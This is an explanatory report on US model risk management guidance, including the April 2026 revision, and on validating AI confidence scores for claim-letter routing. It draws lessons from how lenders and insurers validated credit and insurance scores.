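The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be qualitative, such as expert opinion, as long as the output is quantitative. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused output, so a sound model can still carry high risk if a bank uses it outside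 the setting it was built for.

Validation has three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, data and assumptions, and the evidence for them. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for a review of each model at least once a year.

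The guiding principle is effective challenge, which means critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence to understand both the method and the business, and enough influence that managers act on their findings.

According to MathWorks' *SR 11-7*, an explainer from a software company, other countries published similar guidance and firms outside banking borrowed from it. The guidance may have spread because it prescribes no formulas, so a firm of any size can scale it up or down. It also covers purchased models as well as those built in-house, and it separates the people who own a model from those who control its risks and those who audit the arrangement. Companies that sell models to banks had a more direct reason to learn it, because banks were supposed to require test results and evidence of sound development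 from them.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, narrower guidance, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | "Complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
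| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Banks addressed | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Depends on the model |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Force | Sets out supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

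The 2026 text puts more weight on materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business its output affects) with its purpose. A bank may do little more than list and monitor its immaterial models, and concentrate on the rest. Effective challenge is nearly unchanged, although the agencies now describe the reviewers' qualifications as expertise, independence and organizational standing.

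In a footnote, the agencies limit the statement about criticism by keeping the power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Examiners will not fault a bank for ignoring the guidance if no harm results, but they might if the bank loses a great deal of money.

The agencies exclude generative AI from the guidance in footnote 3, where they describe it and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that banks should use their own risk management and governance to determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies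 may need a different approach.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that brought the change to national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It said the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), an opinion piece, noted that this promise had no timeline. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published the request.

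### Is a confidence score a "model"?

Under the 2011 definition, a self-reported score was probably a model or part of one. A language model is a statistical method, a claim letter is a qualitative input, and a score of 0.93 is a quantitative estimate of the chance that the letter is in the right category. The score fits the definition better than the answer it accompanies, because a category such as "motor claim" isn't a quantity.

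Footnote 3 now excludes it. Some of the other scores that companies use are harder to classify. A probe of a language model's hidden states generates no text and outputs a probability, so it looks like the "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" that the agencies kept in scope. A share of matching answers is simple arithmetic on generative output, and both the simple arithmetic and the generative source suggest that it is excluded.

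A statistical calibrator is the most interesting boundary case. What follows is inference from the text, because the agencies haven't addressed it. Suppose the hypothetical company is a bank, and its analysts use letters that staff have already checked to fit a formula that corrects the reported score $c$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,\ell)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is logistic regression, a standard tool for estimating the probability of an event. If the fit gives $a = 0.22$ and $b = 0.7$, a reported score of 0.96 becomes 0.92 and a reported 0.90 becomes 0.85. A letter then needs a reported score of about 0.944 for its corrected score to reach 0.90.

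The language model is out of scope, but the formula applies statistical theory to input data and produces a quantitative estimate. The definition does not depend on where the input came from. A bank could reply that a formula with two fitted numbers and one input is too simple to be a "complex" method, or that the formula has no use apart from the language model, so the two form a single generative system. Both replies are arguable, but the case for coverage looks stronger. The agencies kept traditional statistical models in scope, and a bank that lists its other logistic regressions as models would have trouble explaining why it left this one out. The consultancy CRA (2026) advises that a bank should be able to explain which of its quantitative approaches are models.

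If that reading is right, a bank that corrects its scores against outcomes has a model to validate, while a bank that trusts the raw scores doesn't, which is a little perverse. On the same reading, the guidance might cover a cutoff estimated from a labeled sample, like the one Snowflake's database engine uses, because it has a statistical basis. It would not cover a cutoff of 0.90 that a manager picked because it sounded high, since that rule has no theory behind it.

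Validating the calibrator would also require considering the excluded language model, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk and the calibrator's only input is the language model's score. When the vendor updates the language model, $a$ and $b$ may immediately be wrong. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which auditors trace a generative tool's output into a bank's credit models and then into its loan-loss reserves.

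### Putting a self-reported score through validation

Whether or not the guidance covers its score, a company can apply each part of it to the score. Under both versions, model development starts with a clear statement of purpose, and many self-reported scores have a problem at this step. Amazon's prompt bases its scores on the strength of the evidence, so a company that reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right is using the score for a purpose its designers didn't specify. The agencies recommend additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, which here means measuring how often values scored 0.95 are right.

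Materiality depends on the cost of errors as well as their number. Suppose that of the 560 misdirected letters a month, 550 cost $20 each to reroute and ten cause a missed deadline that costs $5,000. The ten account for $50,000 of the monthly loss and the other 550 for $11,000. A single threshold for all 7,000 automated letters treats them as equally important. Exposure can also change without any change to the model. If a manager lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 to clear a backlog, the system routes more letters automatically, and a review that approved the score for use at 0.90 no longer covers how it is used.

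A self-reported score does worst on **conceptual soundness**. An analyst defending a credit score can name its inputs and explain why missed payments predict default. Nobody at the company can explain why one letter got 0.93 and another 0.88, and the vendor's engineers probably can't either. Researchers with full access to a small Qwen model traced overconfidence to components of it, but they were still far from being able to explain a single score.

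In 2026 the agencies accepted that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than theory for some models. A company could follow this approach by comparing the reported confidence score with the agreement among repeated answers, and by testing the score with reworded prompts. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a large change in output after a small change in input can indicate an unstable model. The acceptable number of threshold crossings like those Meyer and colleagues found depends on the use, so the company should set a limit before it sees the result.

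Good results on these tests would not supply the missing theory. A theory gives reviewers a reason to expect that a score will work on letters unlike the ones they tested. Without it, the evidence covers only letters like those in the sample, and reviewers have to test again for a new product line or letter format.

The company therefore has to rely mainly on **outcomes analysis**, but it has no recorded outcomes for its 7,000 automated letters. Complaints reveal some misdirected letters, but there is no reason to think those are a fair sample, so the company has to check some automated letters at random.

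The 2011 guidance describes how to use such a sample. In back-testing, analysts compare actual outcomes with the model's forecasts for a period not used to build it, and investigate when the results fall outside an expected range. Suppose staff check 400 automated letters whose mean score is 0.96. If the scores are calibrated, about 16 letters should be wrong, and chance alone would rarely push the count outside 8 to 24. If the true accuracy were 0.92, staff would find about 32 wrong letters, enough to reject the stated confidence after an afternoon of reading, or perhaps a few.

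Companies can easily mistake agreement between two models, such as the two in Snowflake's engine, for an actual outcome. In the 2011 guidance, this comparison is called benchmarking, and the agencies caution that a benchmark is only "an alternative prediction". A close match therefore offers only limited reassurance, because if the small and large models make the same mistake, they will agree on the wrong category.

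**Monitoring** depends on knowing when the model has changed. The 2011 guidance calls for controls that prevent unapproved changes to the code and log every approved one. For a self-reported score, those controls should cover the prompt as well as the software. They should also cover the vendor's version of the language model if the contract lets the company keep that version fixed.

The 2026 guidance dropped a rule on overrides that a company may want to keep. Banks were to record why staff overruled a model and track how those decisions turned out, because frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs work. The one-click skip in Amazon's document tool is an override, since the threshold had flagged the document for human review. Logging those clicks and later checking the skipped documents would show whether reviewers are correcting a bad threshold or just clearing a queue.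 The automated stream will have few overrides because nobody sees the cases, so a lack of overrides there is not evidence that the score works.

**Effective challenge** needs people. A second language model that rates the first one's answers may catch errors, but a person has to tell the operations manager to raise the threshold. The manager may resist if the company judges the project by coverage. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users rarely challenge a result that favors them, and may conclude that model risk is low because the results look good for the business. Rising coverage at a steady threshold is such a result, but it could mean that the letters have become easier, or that the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

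A small company doesn't need a validation department, because the 2026 text gives more weight to the quality of the review than to how the company is organized. A claims supervisor with no stake in the automation project could do much of the work if she has access to a statistician and the authority to send all letters back to staff.

**Vendor products** fall under both versions of the guidance. A bank that can't see inside a purchased model should rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and should monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes. Google, which sells AI services to banks, argues in a position paper that documentation is sufficient if it lets the bank use and validate a model and understand its design, and that disclosing code is "unnecessary and unhelpful". This is mostly right for a confidence score, because the code wouldn't show whether values scored 0.90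 are correct nine times in ten. The bank would benefit far more from knowing whether the vendor fitted the score to outcomes, on what kinds of documents, and how much warning customers will get before the score changes. Microsoft advises recalibrating thresholds after a change of model, but customers can follow that advice only if they know about the change.

The opinion piece in American Banker makes a broader objection, that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors update continuously and that users keep applying to new problems. This is a fair point about open-ended assistants. But a letter sorter has one task and a fixed list of categories, so a company can test one version of it, with one prompt, on a few thousand old letters whose correct categories it already knows. The company can't rely on the result after the next update, as the 2011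 guidance also implied when it called for new validation after any material change.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the name the OCC adopted for AI following an executive order, and it includes modest systems. Because the April guidance still covers other AI, the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that footnote 3 left out.

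The OCC's main idea is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow. It suggests that banks may classify their uses by consequence, by how much authority they give the system and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. For the claim letters, this shifts attention from the quality of the score to what happens after a letter passes. Light controls may be enough if a wrongly sorted letter sits in the wrong inbox for a day, but the same score at the same threshold needs much stronger controls if the error triggers an automatic denial.

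Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a component on human review that distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. The company's 3,000 escalated letters have a human in the loop. The other 7,000 have a human on the loop only if someone is actively monitoring them. A dashboard of coverage and mean confidence doesn't meet that condition, because neither figure changes when accuracy falls.

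The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Expected calibration error is an average, so it could look excellent even in a month when the model sent a court summons to the marketing department with 0.98 confidence. A company that takes this suggestion seriously would probably keep a short list of letter types that always go to a person, whatever their score.

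Under the testing component, the range, rigor, frequency and independence of tests can vary with materiality. Under the component on model risk, some of the existing principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same input or depend on a vendor's updates. Neither component sets numbers, so an examiner would have to judge how many automated letters a bank should check each month.

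The framework sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most will surely read it anyway, since it indicates what examiners may ask. Examiners were already asking banks about AI before the framework came out. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report from June, described AI as a standing topic in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Examiners asked how banks limit their models' behavior, how they organize human review and whether they can shut a system down in an emergency, but did not require specific practices.

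### State and foreign supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September 2026 that examiners may use for AI. Few American banks have more than $30 billion in assets, so the playbook is relevant to many institutions that the April guidance largely leaves out. The playbook is a tool for examiners, not a rule. The Treasury Department has also released voluntary material. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes an AI risk management framework for financial firms and a glossary, the first two of six planned resources.

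The UK and Canada define a model more broadly than US supervisors now do. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to set capital. Its definition resembles the 2011 US definition but also includes qualitative outputs, so it could cover a language model's choice of category as well as its score. Canada's Guideline E-23, finalized in September 2025 and due to take effect on May 1, 2027, includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition. It also applies to federally regulated insurers, so a Canadian insurer that automated its claim letters would have to determine whether its system counts as a model.

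Singapore's central bank has drafted separate guidelines on AI risk, which it released for consultation in November 2025. The draft covers generative AI and AI agents, and in it the bank asks financial institutions to match their controls to the risk of each use. The final text may differ.

### Extend the old practice, write new rules or leave it to firms?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to keep these systems safe and should build on them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* also treats the core principles of model risk management as a good starting point. Since nobody can test every scenario in advance, the trade group suggests relying more on continuous monitoring, audits and automatic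 circuit breakers. A threshold makes a circuit breaker easy to build, because the company can set the threshold to 1 and send every letter below complete confidence to staff. But a breaker trips only on errors that somebody has measured, so it depends on the random checks described above.

Others want binding rules. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The guidance itself supplies a practical argument for this side. Effective challenge requires influence, and a bank's reviewers used to get some of their influence from the examiners.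 A reviewer who wants to stop the business from lowering a threshold is in a weaker position when the business can answer that the guidance excludes the model and that ignoring the guidance carries no penalty.

The case for leaving the matter to firms starts with the harm that delay causes. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has complained that examiners sometimes discourage responsible use of AI by applying outdated expectations, according to PYMNTS. It also wants regulators to weigh the risks of not innovating. Those risks are real for claim letters, since a backlog delays every claimant. Bowman expects banks' other risk management practices to fill the gap. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took an OCC risk report in May as a sign that the gap would be temporary, and the November framework partly supports that reading.

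Whether voluntary guidance is enough depends largely on who bears the consequences of errors. If a misdirected letter costs the company $20 in rerouting, the company has good reason to measure its error rate and set the threshold sensibly, with or without a supervisor. If an error instead makes a claimant wait an extra month, and the claimant never learns that a score was involved, the company could run the same system for years without finding out. Voluntary guidance is weak protection against errors like that. A binding rule would have to require companies to validate the scores, but it could rely mostly on existing methods, because outcomes analysis, change control and independent review apply to these scores with little alteration.

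## How have lenders validated credit scores?

Lenders validate a credit score by comparing it with repayment records. They test it on accounts that weren't used to build it, and after launch they check whether borrowers at each score level repay as often as forecast.

Two documents written for US bank examiners describe most of the practice. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin with a long appendix, covers the checks banks should make and the mistakes examiners had found. The OCC (2026) rescinded the bulletin and its appendix in April 2026, but the checks are mostly statistical and work as well as before. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual on credit card lending, covers much of the same material in text that dates from 2007.

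### Building and testing a scorecard

A scorecard is a table of points. An applicant gets points for each fact on the application or credit report, such as time at the current address, and the total is the score.

Before analysts can assign points, they have to define a bad account. For borrowers with good credit, the FDIC says a typical definition includes payments at least 90 days late, adverse public records, and debts the bank has written off. This definition involves some judgment, since someone has to choose the 90-day cutoff, and an account that is 60 days late may count as neither good nor bad. But once the definition is written down, two people should label the same account the same way.

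The analysts then need a sample, normally with at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants. Bad accounts are the hardest to collect because they are rare. If 2% of accounts go bad, a lender needs 50,000 accounts to find 1,000 bad ones. The accounts also have to be old enough for borrowers to have had time to default, so the OCC expected the data to come from two to three years before launch, which means a new scorecard is already somewhat out of date.

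Reviewers can read the finished table line by line. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) favor inputs that move the prediction in one consistent direction, as when higher income leads to a better score. Reviewers can easily spot and challenge a line that moves the score in the opposite direction.

Someone who did not design the scorecard then tests it on accounts that were not used to build it. Accounts from the same years as the sample show whether the points merely fit quirks of the sample. Accounts from a later period are a harder test, because the link between the inputs and repayment may have changed.

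Suppose an invented lender tests its scorecard on 10,000 later accounts, from a time when it approved nearly everyone.

| Score band | Accounts | Bad accounts | Bad rate | Good-to-bad odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| High | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 99 to 1 |

Lenders call this an odds chart. Two common statistics summarize how well the score separates good accounts from bad. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (K-S) is the largest gap between two running totals:

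$$\text{KS} = \max_s \,\bigl|F_{\text{bad}}(s) - F_{\text{good}}(s)\bigr|$$

Here $F_{\text{bad}}(s)$ is the share of bad accounts that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{good}}(s)$ is the same share for good accounts. The low band holds 400 of the 600 bad accounts (67%) and 1,600 of the 9,400 good ones (17%), a gap of 0.50. At the top of the middle band the gap is 0.44, so the K-S, which is the largest gap, is 0.50.

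The Gini coefficient is AUROC on a different scale, with 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one:

$$\text{Gini} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

This scorecard has an AUROC of 0.80 and a Gini of 0.60.

According to the FDIC, a model that separates and ranks accounts on the held-out sample counts as valid. The OCC noted that developers often make the same argument about models already in use. But ranking is not enough for a lender choosing a cut-off, because that choice depends on the actual odds.

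### Setting the cut-off

The cut-off is the score below which the lender refuses credit. If a good account earns $g$ and a bad one loses $L$, lending at a given score pays when

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} > \frac{L}{g}$$

If a good account earns $200 and a bad one loses $2,000, the lender needs more than 10 good accounts for every bad one to make a profit. The low band would lose $480,000, the middle band would earn $270,000, and the high band would earn $890,000. The cut-off therefore belongs at the bottom of the middle band.

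Now suppose the economy weakens and the odds halve in every band. The OCC's illustration used a shift of this size, with the odds at a score of 200 falling from 60:1 to 30:1. For the invented lender, the middle band's odds fall to 9.5:1, and a profit of $270,000 becomes a loss of about $29,000. The Gini is still 0.60 because borrowers with higher scores are still safer than those with lower scores. A lender that tracked only K-S and Gini would see almost no sign of the problem.

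Lenders can detect inaccurate odds by comparing the predicted and actual bad rates in each score band. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 borrowers at a given score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The bank should then recalibrate by assigning its own bad rate to that score. The chapter treats this as a normal part of using a bureau score, because the ranking of borrowers usually holds from one bank to another even though the exact odds change.

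The OCC also described a worse case, in which the odds rise less steeply with the score than they used to, so the score sorts borrowers less well. A lender can respond to halved odds by raising the cut-off, but in this worse case it may need a new scorecard, which the OCC expected to take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

### Tracking the score after launch

It can take 18 to 24 months for a lender to find out whether it approved the right applicants. Lenders "cannot wait for backtesting results" (OCC workshop slides, 2006), so they produce front-end reports on who is applying as well as back-end reports on who repays. The front-end reports are available soon after launch.

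The usual front-end measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of scores with the one at development:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of applicants expected in band $i$, and $a_i$ is the actual share. If the invented lender's shares move from 20%, 30% and 50% to 10%, 30% and 60%, the calculation is:

| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
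|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 × ln(0.5) = 0.069 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 × ln(1.2) = 0.018 |

The total is about 0.088. By custom, analysts treat an index under 0.10 as stable, look into values from 0.10 to 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major shift. These thresholds are not significance tests. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0004, so the shift in the example is certainly real, but by custom it's too small to worry about. The index also can't show whether applicants have become better or worse.

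The PSI doesn't use outcomes, so it would be zero if every band's odds halved while the mix of applicants stayed the same. It is better at detecting changes in that mix, such as those the OCC reported in banks' marketing. A bank would mail credit offers to people in a chosen range of scores and forecast its losses from the expected replies. The OCC said it was "not unusual" for losses to far exceed the forecast even though each score range performed almost exactly as predicted, because people with weaker scores had accepted the offers more often than expected and people with stronger scores less often.

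Suppose the invented lender expects 3,000 middle-band customers and 5,000 high-band ones, with 200 bad accounts in total, but gets 6,000 and 2,000. At the same bad rates, it ends up with 320 bad accounts, 60% more than planned. The PSI is 0.60, which the lender could calculate as soon as the replies arrived.

When results differ from the forecast, the lender has to work out whether the market or its own policy changed. The OCC recommended keeping a dated log of events that affect lending, such as a marketing campaign or a new rule on collateral, and observed that many banks didn't keep one.

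Override reports cover the cases where staff overruled the score. The OCC defined two rates:

$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{refusals above the cut-off}}{\text{applicants above the cut-off}} \qquad \text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{approvals below the cut-off}}{\text{applicants below the cut-off}}$$

If staff approve 100 of the 2,000 low-band applicants, the low-side override rate is 5%. The OCC wanted banks to sort overrides by reason and track the accounts' performance. Some overrides come from bank policy, some from information the scorecard lacks (a large deposit at the bank, for example), and some from what the OCC called "gut feeling". If the 100 approved applicants default at the band's 20% rate or higher, the staff who approved them probably had no useful information beyond what the scorecard includes, and the bank should phase those overrides out.

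Some banks sent every applicant who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and excluded these applicants from their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from 210. Human judgment makes the most difference for marginal applicants, so excluding them removes the most useful part of the override report.

Banks did not always follow this advice. By 1997 examiners had found staff who weren't trained to monitor scorecards, scorecards used for products and regions they weren't built for, and too many overrides. Four years later an OCC official said examiners were finding a growing number of fundamentally flawed scoring models in fair lending reviews, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001).

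### How would refused applicants have paid?

A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Once the invented lender refuses the low band, it has outcomes for only the other 8,000 applicants. The Gini among those is 0.38, down from 0.60. The scorecard and the applicants haven't changed, but the data no longer include the very risky applicants, who were the easiest for the score to get right.

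This also affects the next scorecard, because analysts would build it from accepted accounts but use it on everyone who applies. Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have paid.

The simplest way to account for refused applicants is to fit a model to the accepted accounts, use it to predict how the refused applicants would have repaid, and refit the model to both groups. The predictions add no new information, so any mistake in the first model passes into the second. Another method gives extra weight to accepted accounts that resemble refused applicants. That works only if accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay equally often. If loan officers turned people down for reasons they didn't write down, the refused group is probably riskier than its records suggest.

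Lenders can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This is real evidence, but it leaves out applicants whom every lender refused, and the other loans may have been smaller or had different terms.

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants below the cut-off at random. If the invented lender approved 100 of its 2,000 low-band applicants at random, it should expect about 20 to go bad, for a net loss of $24,000. Its estimate of the band's bad rate would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It would also have to wait up to two years for the results, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay. The FDIC considered the cost prohibitive and the loans potentially harmful if their only purpose was to improve a model.

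Low-side overrides are loans that staff approved even though the applicants scored below the cut-off. Their outcomes are known, but they aren't a fair sample of applicants below the cut-off, because staff chose them for looking better than their scores.

### Regulation B's legal test

Validation has a specific legal consequence in US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts the use of an applicant's age, but a lender may include age in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Even then, the system can't count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. The definition is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, and it has four conditions:

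- The data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- The developer built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep its predictive ability.

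The first condition refers to applicants, not just to borrowers, so the problem of refused applicants is part of the legal test as well.

A lender can buy a credit scoring system from someone else, but must validate it on its own customers once there are enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere.

Regulation B sets no fixed schedule for revalidation. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, the CFPB asks lenders to revalidate often enough to meet professional statistical standards. It suggests checking either the delinquency rate in each score interval or the stability of the applicant population. Checking population stability is quicker, but on its own it would miss the halved odds described above.

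### Approving scores for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders, and their choice of credit score shapes most of the mortgage market. The ABA Banking Journal reported in 2022 that they had relied on one family of scores, Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years. Under a 2018 law, they could require a credit score only if it came from a model they had validated and approved, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), had to write the standards.

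The FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) describes a four-phase process. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invite applications, then check that each is complete. In the third phase, they test the score by itself for accuracy, reliability and integrity. In the fourth, which can last 240 days, they test it again inside their own systems and consider its effects on fair lending, operations and competition. The FHFA then has 45 days to approve or reject their decision.

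The two rounds of testing are separate because the companies used the same score differently. At the time, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system had a minimum score, while Freddie Mac's treated the score as one factor among several. A small error near the minimum could change a decision at Fannie Mae but hardly matter at Freddie Mac.

Classic FICO went through the process too. The FHFA expected it to pass because of its history of use, and Fannie Mae approved it for continued use, according to the company's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. In October 2022 the FHFA approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) reports that both use 24 months of a borrower's credit history, while older scores use a snapshot.

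Switching to the new credit scores has taken longer than approving them. The switch was delayed from early 2024 to late 2025 after the industry and Congress objected, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. In 2025 the FHFA made VantageScore 4.0 optional. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Liezel Once, 2026) gives the current schedule.

| | VantageScore 4.0 | FICO 10T |
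|---|---|---|
| Approval | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| First loans, from selected lenders | From April 2026 | December 2027 (target) |
| Open to all lenders | September 2026 | September 2028 (target) |

In September 2026, 37% of the conventional loan applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system had a VantageScore 4.0. The score's developer had already released version 5.0 in July (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

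Changing the score takes so long partly because other rules depend on it. Loan prices and the capital requirements for mortgage insurers both use credit scores, so both have to be recalibrated when the score changes. The scales don't match either. Once quotes an executive at a large mortgage lender who described borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, enough of a difference to change the price of a loan. His company benefits from the newer score, so he may have picked a favorable example, but a cut-off of 660 clearly can't mean the same thing on both scales.

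Lenders can test the new scores on past loans instead of waiting years for results. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical scores, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* (2026). The FICO 10T file covers loans the two companies acquired from April 2013 to September 2025. Lenders can compare scores calculated from old credit records with how those borrowers later repaid their loans.

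### What carries over to AI confidence scores

A company that tests its letter sorter on old letters can use the results to draw up an odds chart, then choose a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews. Later letters make a better test than a random sample of the old ones, for the same reason that later accounts make a better test of a credit score.

Regulation B's rule on purchased systems would also be a sensible policy for purchased confidence scores, although no law requires it. Under that policy, a score would have to work on the company's own letters, whatever the vendor's tests show. The FDIC gave similar advice about the earlier "confidence scores" that vendors of property valuation software often attach to their estimates, in various formats and by various methods. It told examiners to find out whether a bank's managers understood what those scores meant and had chosen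 confidence levels that suited the risk of each transaction.

The PSI can be used with any score, but the usual warning threshold may be too loose. If the share of letters scoring at least 0.90 rises from 70% to 80%, the PSI calculated from two groups, letters below 0.90 and the rest, is only 0.054. Lenders customarily treat that value as stable, even though 1,000 more letters a month would go out without review.

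The biggest difference is that a lender doesn't have to look for outcomes, because a borrower who stops paying shows up in its accounts. A misdirected letter may go unnoticed, and two clerks may disagree about where it belonged. But a clerk can check a letter the day it arrives, so the company could learn in a week what takes a lender up to two years.

Lenders rarely change their scorecards, so they can gather evidence about the same one for years. Language models change often, and an update may make earlier evidence out of date. A company that waited as long for results as a lender does would often be validating a model it had stopped using, so it needs results sooner.

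Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants who fall below their cutoff and are refused, whereas the company lacks them for the letters that pass its cutoff and are automated. This makes random sampling far more practical for the company. The lender in the invented example would lose $24,000 on its 100 test loans, but a clerk could check 100 automated letters in a few hours without harming anyone.

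## How have insurers and their regulators checked insurance scores?

US insurers test an insurance score much as lenders test a credit score, by comparing it with what happened to past customers. The main difference is that state regulators also take part. In many states, an insurer has to file its scoring model with the regulator, and a state can forbid the use of a score even if it predicts well.

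### What the scores predict

A credit-based insurance score summarizes a person's credit history, including late payments, debts relative to credit limits and the age of accounts. Insurers use it to predict claims, not whether the customer will pay the premiums. According to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress, the first modern version went on sale in 1993. By 2007, all of the 15 largest car insurers used such scores.

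To build one, developers take a sample of policies with known losses and look up each customer's credit record at the start of the period. They then fit a model that predicts the losses from those records. Some models predict how often customers will claim, but more often the target is the loss ratio:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\text{claims paid}}{\text{premiums received}}$$

Premiums already reflect age and driving history, so the loss ratio helps isolate what credit history adds. Suppose drivers with high scores cost an insurer $600 a year on average and pay $1,000, while drivers with low scores cost $900 and pay $1,200 because more of them are young. The low scorers cost 50% more, but their loss ratio is only 25% higher, at 0.75 against 0.60, because existing prices account for the rest of the difference. This works only if those prices are accurate for age and the other factors.

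An insurer can use the score in underwriting, when it assigns the applicant to a risk pool with a base premium, and in rating, when it adjusts that premium for the individual. Critics objected that credit records contain errors, that the scores penalize people who have been through a medical or economic crisis, and that poor and minority customers would pay more.

### The FTC's car insurance study

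Congress ordered the FTC to investigate insurance scores. Five insurers, which together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, supplied data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The full sample contained 1.4 million policies.

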